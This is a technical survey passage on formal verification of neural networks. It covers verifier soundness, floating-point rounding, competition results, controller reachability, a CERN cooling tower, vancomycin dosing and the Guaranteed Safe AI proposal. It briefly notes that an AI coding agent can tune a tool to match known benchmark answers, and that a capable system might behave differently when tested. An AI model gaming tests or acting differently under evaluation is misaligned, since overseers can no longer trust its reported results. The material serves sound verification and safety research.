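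As in the taxiing benchmark, the proofs cover only images the generator can produce. Wu and colleagues suggest examining each counterexample to see whether the generator or the classifier is at fault, but this check can't reveal difficult images the generator can't produce. Despite the paper's title, ordinary image-processing code produced the shifts. The generator scales the effect of δ for each image, so δ has no physical unit and a proof for δ = 0.1 can't be translated into metres of visibility.

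The method extends to regression most easily when the shift shouldn't change the correct output. Fog doesn't change the distance to the car ahead, for example, so the verifier can check that the estimate stays within a fixed tolerance. If the shift changes the correct output, as moving the camera would, the specification has to include the correct value for each generated image.

### Choosing networks by verified disagreement

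Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, use a verifier when no reference function is available. They start from the idea that networks which have learned the right rule resemble one another, whereas each unsuccessful network is wrong in its own way. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train several networks on the same task, changing only the random seed, and keep those that do well on familiar inputs.
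2. For each pair, join the two networks at the input and use a verifier to find the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in a chosen box.
3. Score each network by its average largest difference from the others, and remove the quarter with the highest scores.
4. Repeat until the remaining scores are similar.

The box can extend far beyond the training data, and the method doesn't need true values. Amir and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with real-valued outputs, then measured how well each network did on unfamiliar inputs.

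| Task | Networks | Good on unfamiliar inputs | Kept by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a longer platform | 16 | 5 | 3, all good |
| Driving out of a valley from a harder start | 16 | 12 | 5, all good |
| Controlling internet traffic under heavy congestion | 16 | 7 | 3, all good |
| Adding two of ten numbers from a range 100 times as wide | 10 | 5 | 3, all good |

Methods that estimate the largest difference with less computation were less reliable than the verifier. A gradient search matched the verifier's answer for only 38 of 120 pairs in the valley task, and the procedure then kept bad networks. It also kept bad networks when it used 1,000 sampled inputs, both in the valley task and in one version of the traffic task. In the pole task, Amir and colleagues tried all 560 possible ensembles of three, and even the one whose members agreed best on 10,000 sampled inputs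 included a bad network. But the verifier needed 48,000 queries for the pole task alone.

The addition task is the closest to ordinary regression, but its result is less impressive than it looks. Amir and colleagues trained 50 networks and kept only the five best and the five worst on unfamiliar inputs. This removed the middling networks, which are the hardest to sort, and the selection used true values that an engineer would not have. Addition is also a linear function, and the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate well under these conditions, so good networks could agree on the correct sum.

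Networks that approximate a curved function can agree with each other and all be wrong. The next member of Yarotsky's family joins five points of the parabola instead of three and continues beyond them with slope 1.75. It differs from the squaring network by at most 0.5 on [0, 3], but at x = 3 it returns 4.5 and the squaring network returns 4, while the correct value is 9. Amir and colleagues state that their method can't guarantee that the chosen networks are correct.

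If two networks differ by d at some input, at least one of them is wrong by d/2 or more there. In the addition task, where the correct sums lie between −2,000 and 2,000, the method also eliminated some networks that had passed the test on unfamiliar inputs. For pairs of these networks, the largest difference within the box averaged 180. In a typical pair, at least one network was therefore wrong by 90 or more somewhere in the box.

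## What a proof assumes about the computer, the verifier and the surrounding system

A verifier's certificates, like the answers Amir and colleagues got from theirs, can be trusted only if the verifier has no relevant bug and the network runs as its formula describes. A certificate also covers only the weights it was computed for. If the network controls a machine, a proof about the network alone does not show what the machine will do.

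### Why the deployed network is a different function

Computers usually handle real numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of rounding, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network adds up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the compiler and the software library. When many additions run in parallel, the order can change from one run to the next, so the same input can give different outputs.

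Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that the first property does not imply the second. A verifier can round lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step. The resulting interval contains both the exact value and the floating-point value for the order of additions the verifier used, but a deployed network that adds in another order can produce a number outside it. Verifying in exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network does not compute in exact arithmetic. To cover every possible order, the verifier would have to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results, which is much harder to compute.

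For ordinary networks the discrepancy is usually tiny. But Szász and colleagues show that someone who knows enough about the target computer can design weights that make the deployed network behave completely differently from its formula. None of the verifiers they tested detected this. Their experiments used classifiers, but their proof is about sums of numbers, so it applies to regression networks too. A company that buys a network from a supplier it does not trust therefore cannot rely on a proof about the formula.

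### What a tolerance margin can absorb

If the developer is honest, only rounding has to be allowed for. If a proof bounds the mathematical network's error by e, and the deployed network's output is always within r of the mathematical network's output, then the deployed network's error is at most e + r. A local stability tolerance grows from δ to δ + 2r, because rounding can shift each of the two outputs being compared by up to r.

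The size of r depends mostly on the numbers inside the network. In 32-bit arithmetic, multiplying n pairs of numbers and adding the products, in any order, gives a rounding error of at most about 0.00000006·n times the sum of the products' absolute values. For a unit with 216 inputs, as in the Airbus stress model, that is 0.000013 times the sum. An error of this size is harmless unless large terms cancel or later layers amplify it. In the spiked squaring network, the three terms that form the spike are about 15,000, −30,000 and 15,000 at x = 1. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 30,000 are 0.002 apart, so the output can be wrong by about 0.001. A proof that bounds every value inside a network, like the one for the helicopter weight estimator, therefore helps to bound the rounding error.

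Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose setting the margin by calculating, for each accuracy requirement, how far the deployed outputs can move before the requirement fails. For one version of the weight estimator, the largest test error was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0, which left a margin of about 0.44. The strictest requirement left a margin of 0.008. Running the network in 32-bit arithmetic on an embedded processor changed no test output by more than 0.0000007, less than a ten-thousandth of that margin. With 14-bit integers the largest change was 0.002, which is still within the margin, but 12-bit integers raised it to 0.02, which is too large.

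This requirement is easier to satisfy than the one in the later helicopter study, which called for exactly equal outputs and was not met in one of nine combinations. However, the largest change comes from 4,288 test inputs, so other inputs could produce a larger one. Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of the limit to future work. They also describe how to make the two networks agree more closely by specifying the number format, then the order of every operation, and finally how the hardware carries out each one. Each added level of detail reduces the discrepancy but takes more work.

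Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so additions are exact and their order doesn't matter, as long as no value overflows. Only multiplications and conversions need rounding, by at most one step each. Szász and colleagues mention it as a route to practically sound verification, because one can bound the total rounding error in advance. However, its range and resolution are limited, and the 12-bit result shows that the resolution can be too coarse.

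Differences can also arise before the network reaches the computer it will run on. Verifiers usually read networks in a common file format called ONNX, so they check a translated copy. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition. Its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations, in a single sentence, so two programs could interpret the same file differently. A working group is preparing a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems.

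### When verifiers give wrong answers

In the main track of the 2026 verification competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The other five had between one and 14, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, which had one. These counts include both false proofs and badly reported counterexamples, so they don't measure how often a proof is false.

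It may also miss false proofs. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false proof earns full points. Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when they share code. For example, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN use the same software library to calculate bounds.

Some tools don't aim to be sound in every case. SobolBox searches for the largest and smallest outputs and reports a property as true if the values it finds are within the limits. Its developer states that such answers are unsound, but only two of the tool's answers counted as wrong. NNV and n2v include a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. An engineer who gets the answer "holds" has to find out which method produced it.

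The stricter rules for counterexamples, described earlier, prevent a different error, in which a true property is judged false. The squaring network satisfies f(x) ≤ x everywhere on [0, 1], but at x = 1.0001 it outputs 1.00015, so a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input would let this point count as a counterexample. The organisers no longer allow any tolerance on the input, and they recompute each output with one fixed version of the standard software for running ONNX files. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds, so cases very close to a limit can still depend on the software used.

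Tests with known answers can reveal errors that all the tools share. One benchmark converts 100 random logical formulas into small networks. Half of the formulas are known to have a solution and half are known not to, so the right answers are known too. Another, called SoundnessBench, includes networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. A tool that reports a property as proved when a planted counterexample violates it is wrong, even if no other tool finds the counterexample. Passing these tests does not prove a verifier correct, for the same reason that test data cannot prove a network correct.

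### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier could instead write down its proof, so that a much simpler program can check it. Suppose the claim is that the squaring network's output is always below x + 0.001 on [0, 1]. Let y be the output of the second ReLU. A counterexample would need 0.5x + y ≥ x + 0.001, which means y − 0.5x ≥ 0.001. This contradicts the linear relaxation, which gives y − 0.5x ≤ 0.

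The proof file only has to list which inequalities to combine and their weights. The checker confirms that each inequality is valid, adds them up using exact fractions and checks that the result is a contradiction. If the verifier used branch and bound, the file contains one list for each part of the region, and the checker also confirms that the parts cover the whole region. Isac, Barrett and colleagues described such a method in 2022 for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. A bug in the verifier can then produce a proof that fails the check, but it cannot cause a false property to be accepted unless the checker is also faulty.

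The 2026 competition did not require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal. Even a checked proof is about the mathematical network, so it still needs a margin for rounding.

Checked proofs would matter most for tools whose code nobody has read closely. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was largely written by an AI coding agent, Claude Code. None of its answers counted as wrong, a better record than the winner's. But most of the benchmarks were already public, and an agent can keep correcting a program until it agrees with known results, so the clean record is weaker evidence that the tool would be right about a new network. Its 1,161 counterexamples are easy to confirm, but accepting its 1,947 proofs requires trusting its code, as with every other tool that produces no checkable proof. A proof checker would remove the need to trust the verifier's code, whether a person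 or an AI wrote it.

### When the weights change

Retraining changes a network's weights, so every certificate no longer applies until someone verifies the property again. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) describes a way to retrain a network while keeping its verified properties. All the test networks are classifiers, and "regression" in the title seems to have its software engineering meaning, in which a new version loses something that worked before.

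Their method stores an interval for every unit in the network with each proof. If every layer turns inputs within its intervals into outputs within the next ones, the property holds. Retraining then has four steps:

1. Sample a few inputs from each certified region, label them with the old network, and add them to the training data.
2. During training, penalise values that leave their stored intervals.
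3. After each pass through the data, check the intervals layer by layer, which is quick.
4. If the check fails, run the verifier again. If that fails too, adjust the biases until the values fit, and widen intervals where the proof allows it.

Ordinary retraining broke 55 of the 102 verified properties, whereas this method kept them all. The first step alone kept 101, and only one network needed its biases adjusted.

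The preserved properties were a poor indicator of accuracy. In one test, a network learned the ten handwritten digits in five stages, two digits at a time. All 25 certificates from the first stage still held, but the final network labelled only 34 percent of test images correctly and got every image of the digits 2 to 7 wrong.

The same steps could work for a network with real-valued outputs, though adjusting a bias affects those outputs more directly. In the squaring network on [0, 1], the first hidden unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. Suppose retraining changes the output to 0.4 times the first unit plus the second unit plus 0.2. The output can then reach 1.1, above the limit of 1. Pham and Sun's rule sets the bias to 0.05, the midpoint of the allowed range from 0 to 0.1. This brings the output back within the limit but lowers every prediction by 0.15. Such a shift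 often leaves a classifier's label unchanged, but it may make a regression network less accurate.

Running the verifier again is often simpler for small networks. Checking 1,000 test points of the Airbus stress model took about five minutes. Repeating the proof also fits EASA's initial approach, which accepts only networks trained offline, so each retrained network is a new version that needs approval.

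### Controllers and feedback

A controller's output changes the state of a machine, and that state determines the controller's next input. Suppose x is a machine's distance from its target, and the squaring network f controls it so that

next x = x − 0.5·f(x)

Reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the machine can reach after one step, then uses that set as the starting point for the next. If x starts between 0.8 and 1, f(x) lies between 0.7 and 1. Interval arithmetic then places the next x between 0.3 and 0.65, while the true range is 0.45 to 0.5. After another step, the computed interval is 0.0625 to 0.575, while the true range is 0.3375 to 0.375. The true range narrows as the machine settles, but the computed interval widens because each step ignores the link between x and f(x). Better tools track this link by describing sets with polynomials or similar representations,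 but the computed sets are still somewhat too large, and the excess accumulates over time.

A Lyapunov certificate is a function that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. With one, a verifier doesn't have to follow the machine step by step. In the example, x itself works. If 0.5x ≤ f(x) ≤ 2x for every x from 0 to 1, then the next x lies between 0 and 0.75x. The verifier has to prove these two inequalities only once, and both hold for the squaring network. By induction, a machine that starts between 0 and 1 is within 0.75^t of its target after t steps, for any t. Barrier certificates use the same idea for safety. They mark a set of safe states, and the verifier proves that no step leads out of it.

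*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four reachability tools on 12 control problems. The table shows how long three of the tools took on some of the problems.

| Task | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Bring a quadrotor drone to a set height | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | Not proved |
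| Steer a robot around an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| The same, with training for robustness | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit | 40 s | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The controllers had at most about a thousand units, and 20 seconds was the longest period over which any tool proved a property for the full range of starting states. JuliaReach also proved the 40-second docking property, but only after halving the range of starting velocities. It succeeded on the quadrotor only when each range of starting values was a hundredth as wide. The two robot controllers show that training can make a network much easier to verify here too.

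The guarantees from Lyapunov and barrier certificates have no time limit, but the 2026 examples are just as small. The barrier certificates in the verification competition involved at most six state variables. Liu's result for a pendulum with two state variables, described earlier, also provides a Lyapunov certificate, because the network's output provably falls at almost exactly the rate at which the pendulum incurs cost. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues call finding valid certificates for large networks an open research problem.

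Both methods need a model of the machine, and a small change to that model can reverse the result. In one of the 2026 problems, a controller swings a pendulum into a permitted range of angles. Three tools proved that it succeeds when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and the same controller fails if it reacts that way. If the real machine in the example above responded six times as strongly, the next x would be x − 3·f(x), and x would jump from 1 to −2. It would stay there, because the network outputs 0 at −2. The two inequalities about f would still be true, but they would no longer imply that the machine approaches its target.

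### A cooling tower at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has studied a neural network that controls a cooling tower for the Large Hadron Collider. The network approximates a conventional controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step. In 2023, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues checked selected properties of the network, including whether it can ever request a fan speed within a certain range. They gave the verifier the claim that the speed never falls in that range, so a counterexample is an input for which the network requests such a speed.

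According to Fink and colleagues, all the verified properties relate a single input to a single output. Checking these properties can reveal a controller that never uses part of the fan's range. It cannot show that the water temperature stays within limits, because the temperature also depends on the tower, the weather and the heat from the collider. A proof about the temperature would need a model of all three. Fink and colleagues add that the current functional safety standard for the process industry, IEC 61511, does not address the use of neural networks for safety functions.

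### A dosing controller for vancomycin

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves that a property of a whole feedback loop holds with no time limit. Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the infection. The network chooses a dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs.

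The patient model treats the body as a single container. A time t after a dose D, that dose contributes the concentration

C(t) = D·k_a/(V·(k_a − k_e))·(e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t))

where k_a is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, k_e the rate at which it removes it, and V the volume of the container. The contribution rises to a peak and then falls. Let P be the peak for one unit of the drug. The network must satisfy

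c + P·f(c) ≤ C_safe

for every concentration c from 0 to the toxic limit C_safe, where f(c) is the dose it chooses. If the limit is 40, the current concentration is 30 and each milligram adds at most 0.02, for example, the dose can be at most 500 milligrams.

The rest of the proof is by induction. Doses are far enough apart that each is past its peak by the time the next is due. From then on, the earlier doses contribute no more than c in total, and the new one adds at most P·f(c), so the concentration never exceeds the limit. The condition is linear in the network's output, so Marabou can verify it for all patients within stated ranges of age, weight and symptoms. The proof assistant Rocq checks every step of the induction, and the specification language Vehicle connects Marabou and Rocq.

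This division of labour is the most useful idea in the paper, because the verifier handles only one step and the proof assistant handles the unlimited time and the exponential functions. The result still depends on several assumptions:

- **The patient.** The values of k_a, k_e and V must be right for the individual. If V is 20 percent smaller than assumed, the 500 milligrams in the example raise the concentration by 12.5 instead of 10, to 42.5.
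- **The route.** The model describes a drug that patients swallow. For severe infections, doctors normally give vancomycin into a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it.
- **The starting point.** The formal theorem adds up only the controller's own doses. Drug already in the blood affects the choice of the first dose but is missing from the total. The same argument would cover it if its concentration is already falling.
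- **The equipment.** Near the toxic limit, the network still outputs a tiny positive dose, which the proof treats as zero. The real system must do the same.
- **The verifier.** Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom and does not check it.

The theorem also does not rule out underdosing, since a network that never gives any drug satisfies it. Sirman and colleagues built their network to demonstrate the method, so they did not evaluate how well it treats patients.

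### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this pattern to much more capable AI systems. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may instead establish a bound on the probability of a violation. In the vancomycin case, the world model is the model of the body, the specification is the toxic limit, and the verifier is Marabou combined with Rocq.

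The argument for the proposal is that tests cover only a sample of situations, and a very capable system might behave differently when tested. The system could output a plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a simple checker would block any plan whose proof fails. The system itself would then not need to be small enough to verify.

The most serious objection concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, so at best they give guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world. Bodies, economies and people's reactions to advice are far harder to model than a pendulum. A second objection is that nobody can define "harm" precisely enough for a specification. Dickson also points out that a proof supplied with a machine does not show that the machine runs the verified program, so someone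 would have to inspect the machine repeatedly.

Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious, allowing for a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. A dosing model, for example, could allow for every plausible value of V. They also propose starting with narrow tasks with clear limits, and monitoring the system so that a simpler backup takes over when observations contradict the model. AI systems could help write the models and proofs, since these can be checked without trusting their author.

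These replies are convincing for tasks like dosing or running an electricity grid, where engineers already rely on models and can measure their errors. They are much less convincing for a general assistant that advises millions of people, because a model that included every way people might react would probably allow some harmful outcome for almost any advice. Monitoring helps only if the backup can still prevent the damage. Making proofs easier to produce does not solve this problem either, because a proof checker cannot test whether the world model is accurate.

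In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach. The closed-loop proofs from 2026 described here still cover much smaller systems than the approach is meant for. The dosing network has 192 hidden units, and its world model is a single equation with three constants for each patient.
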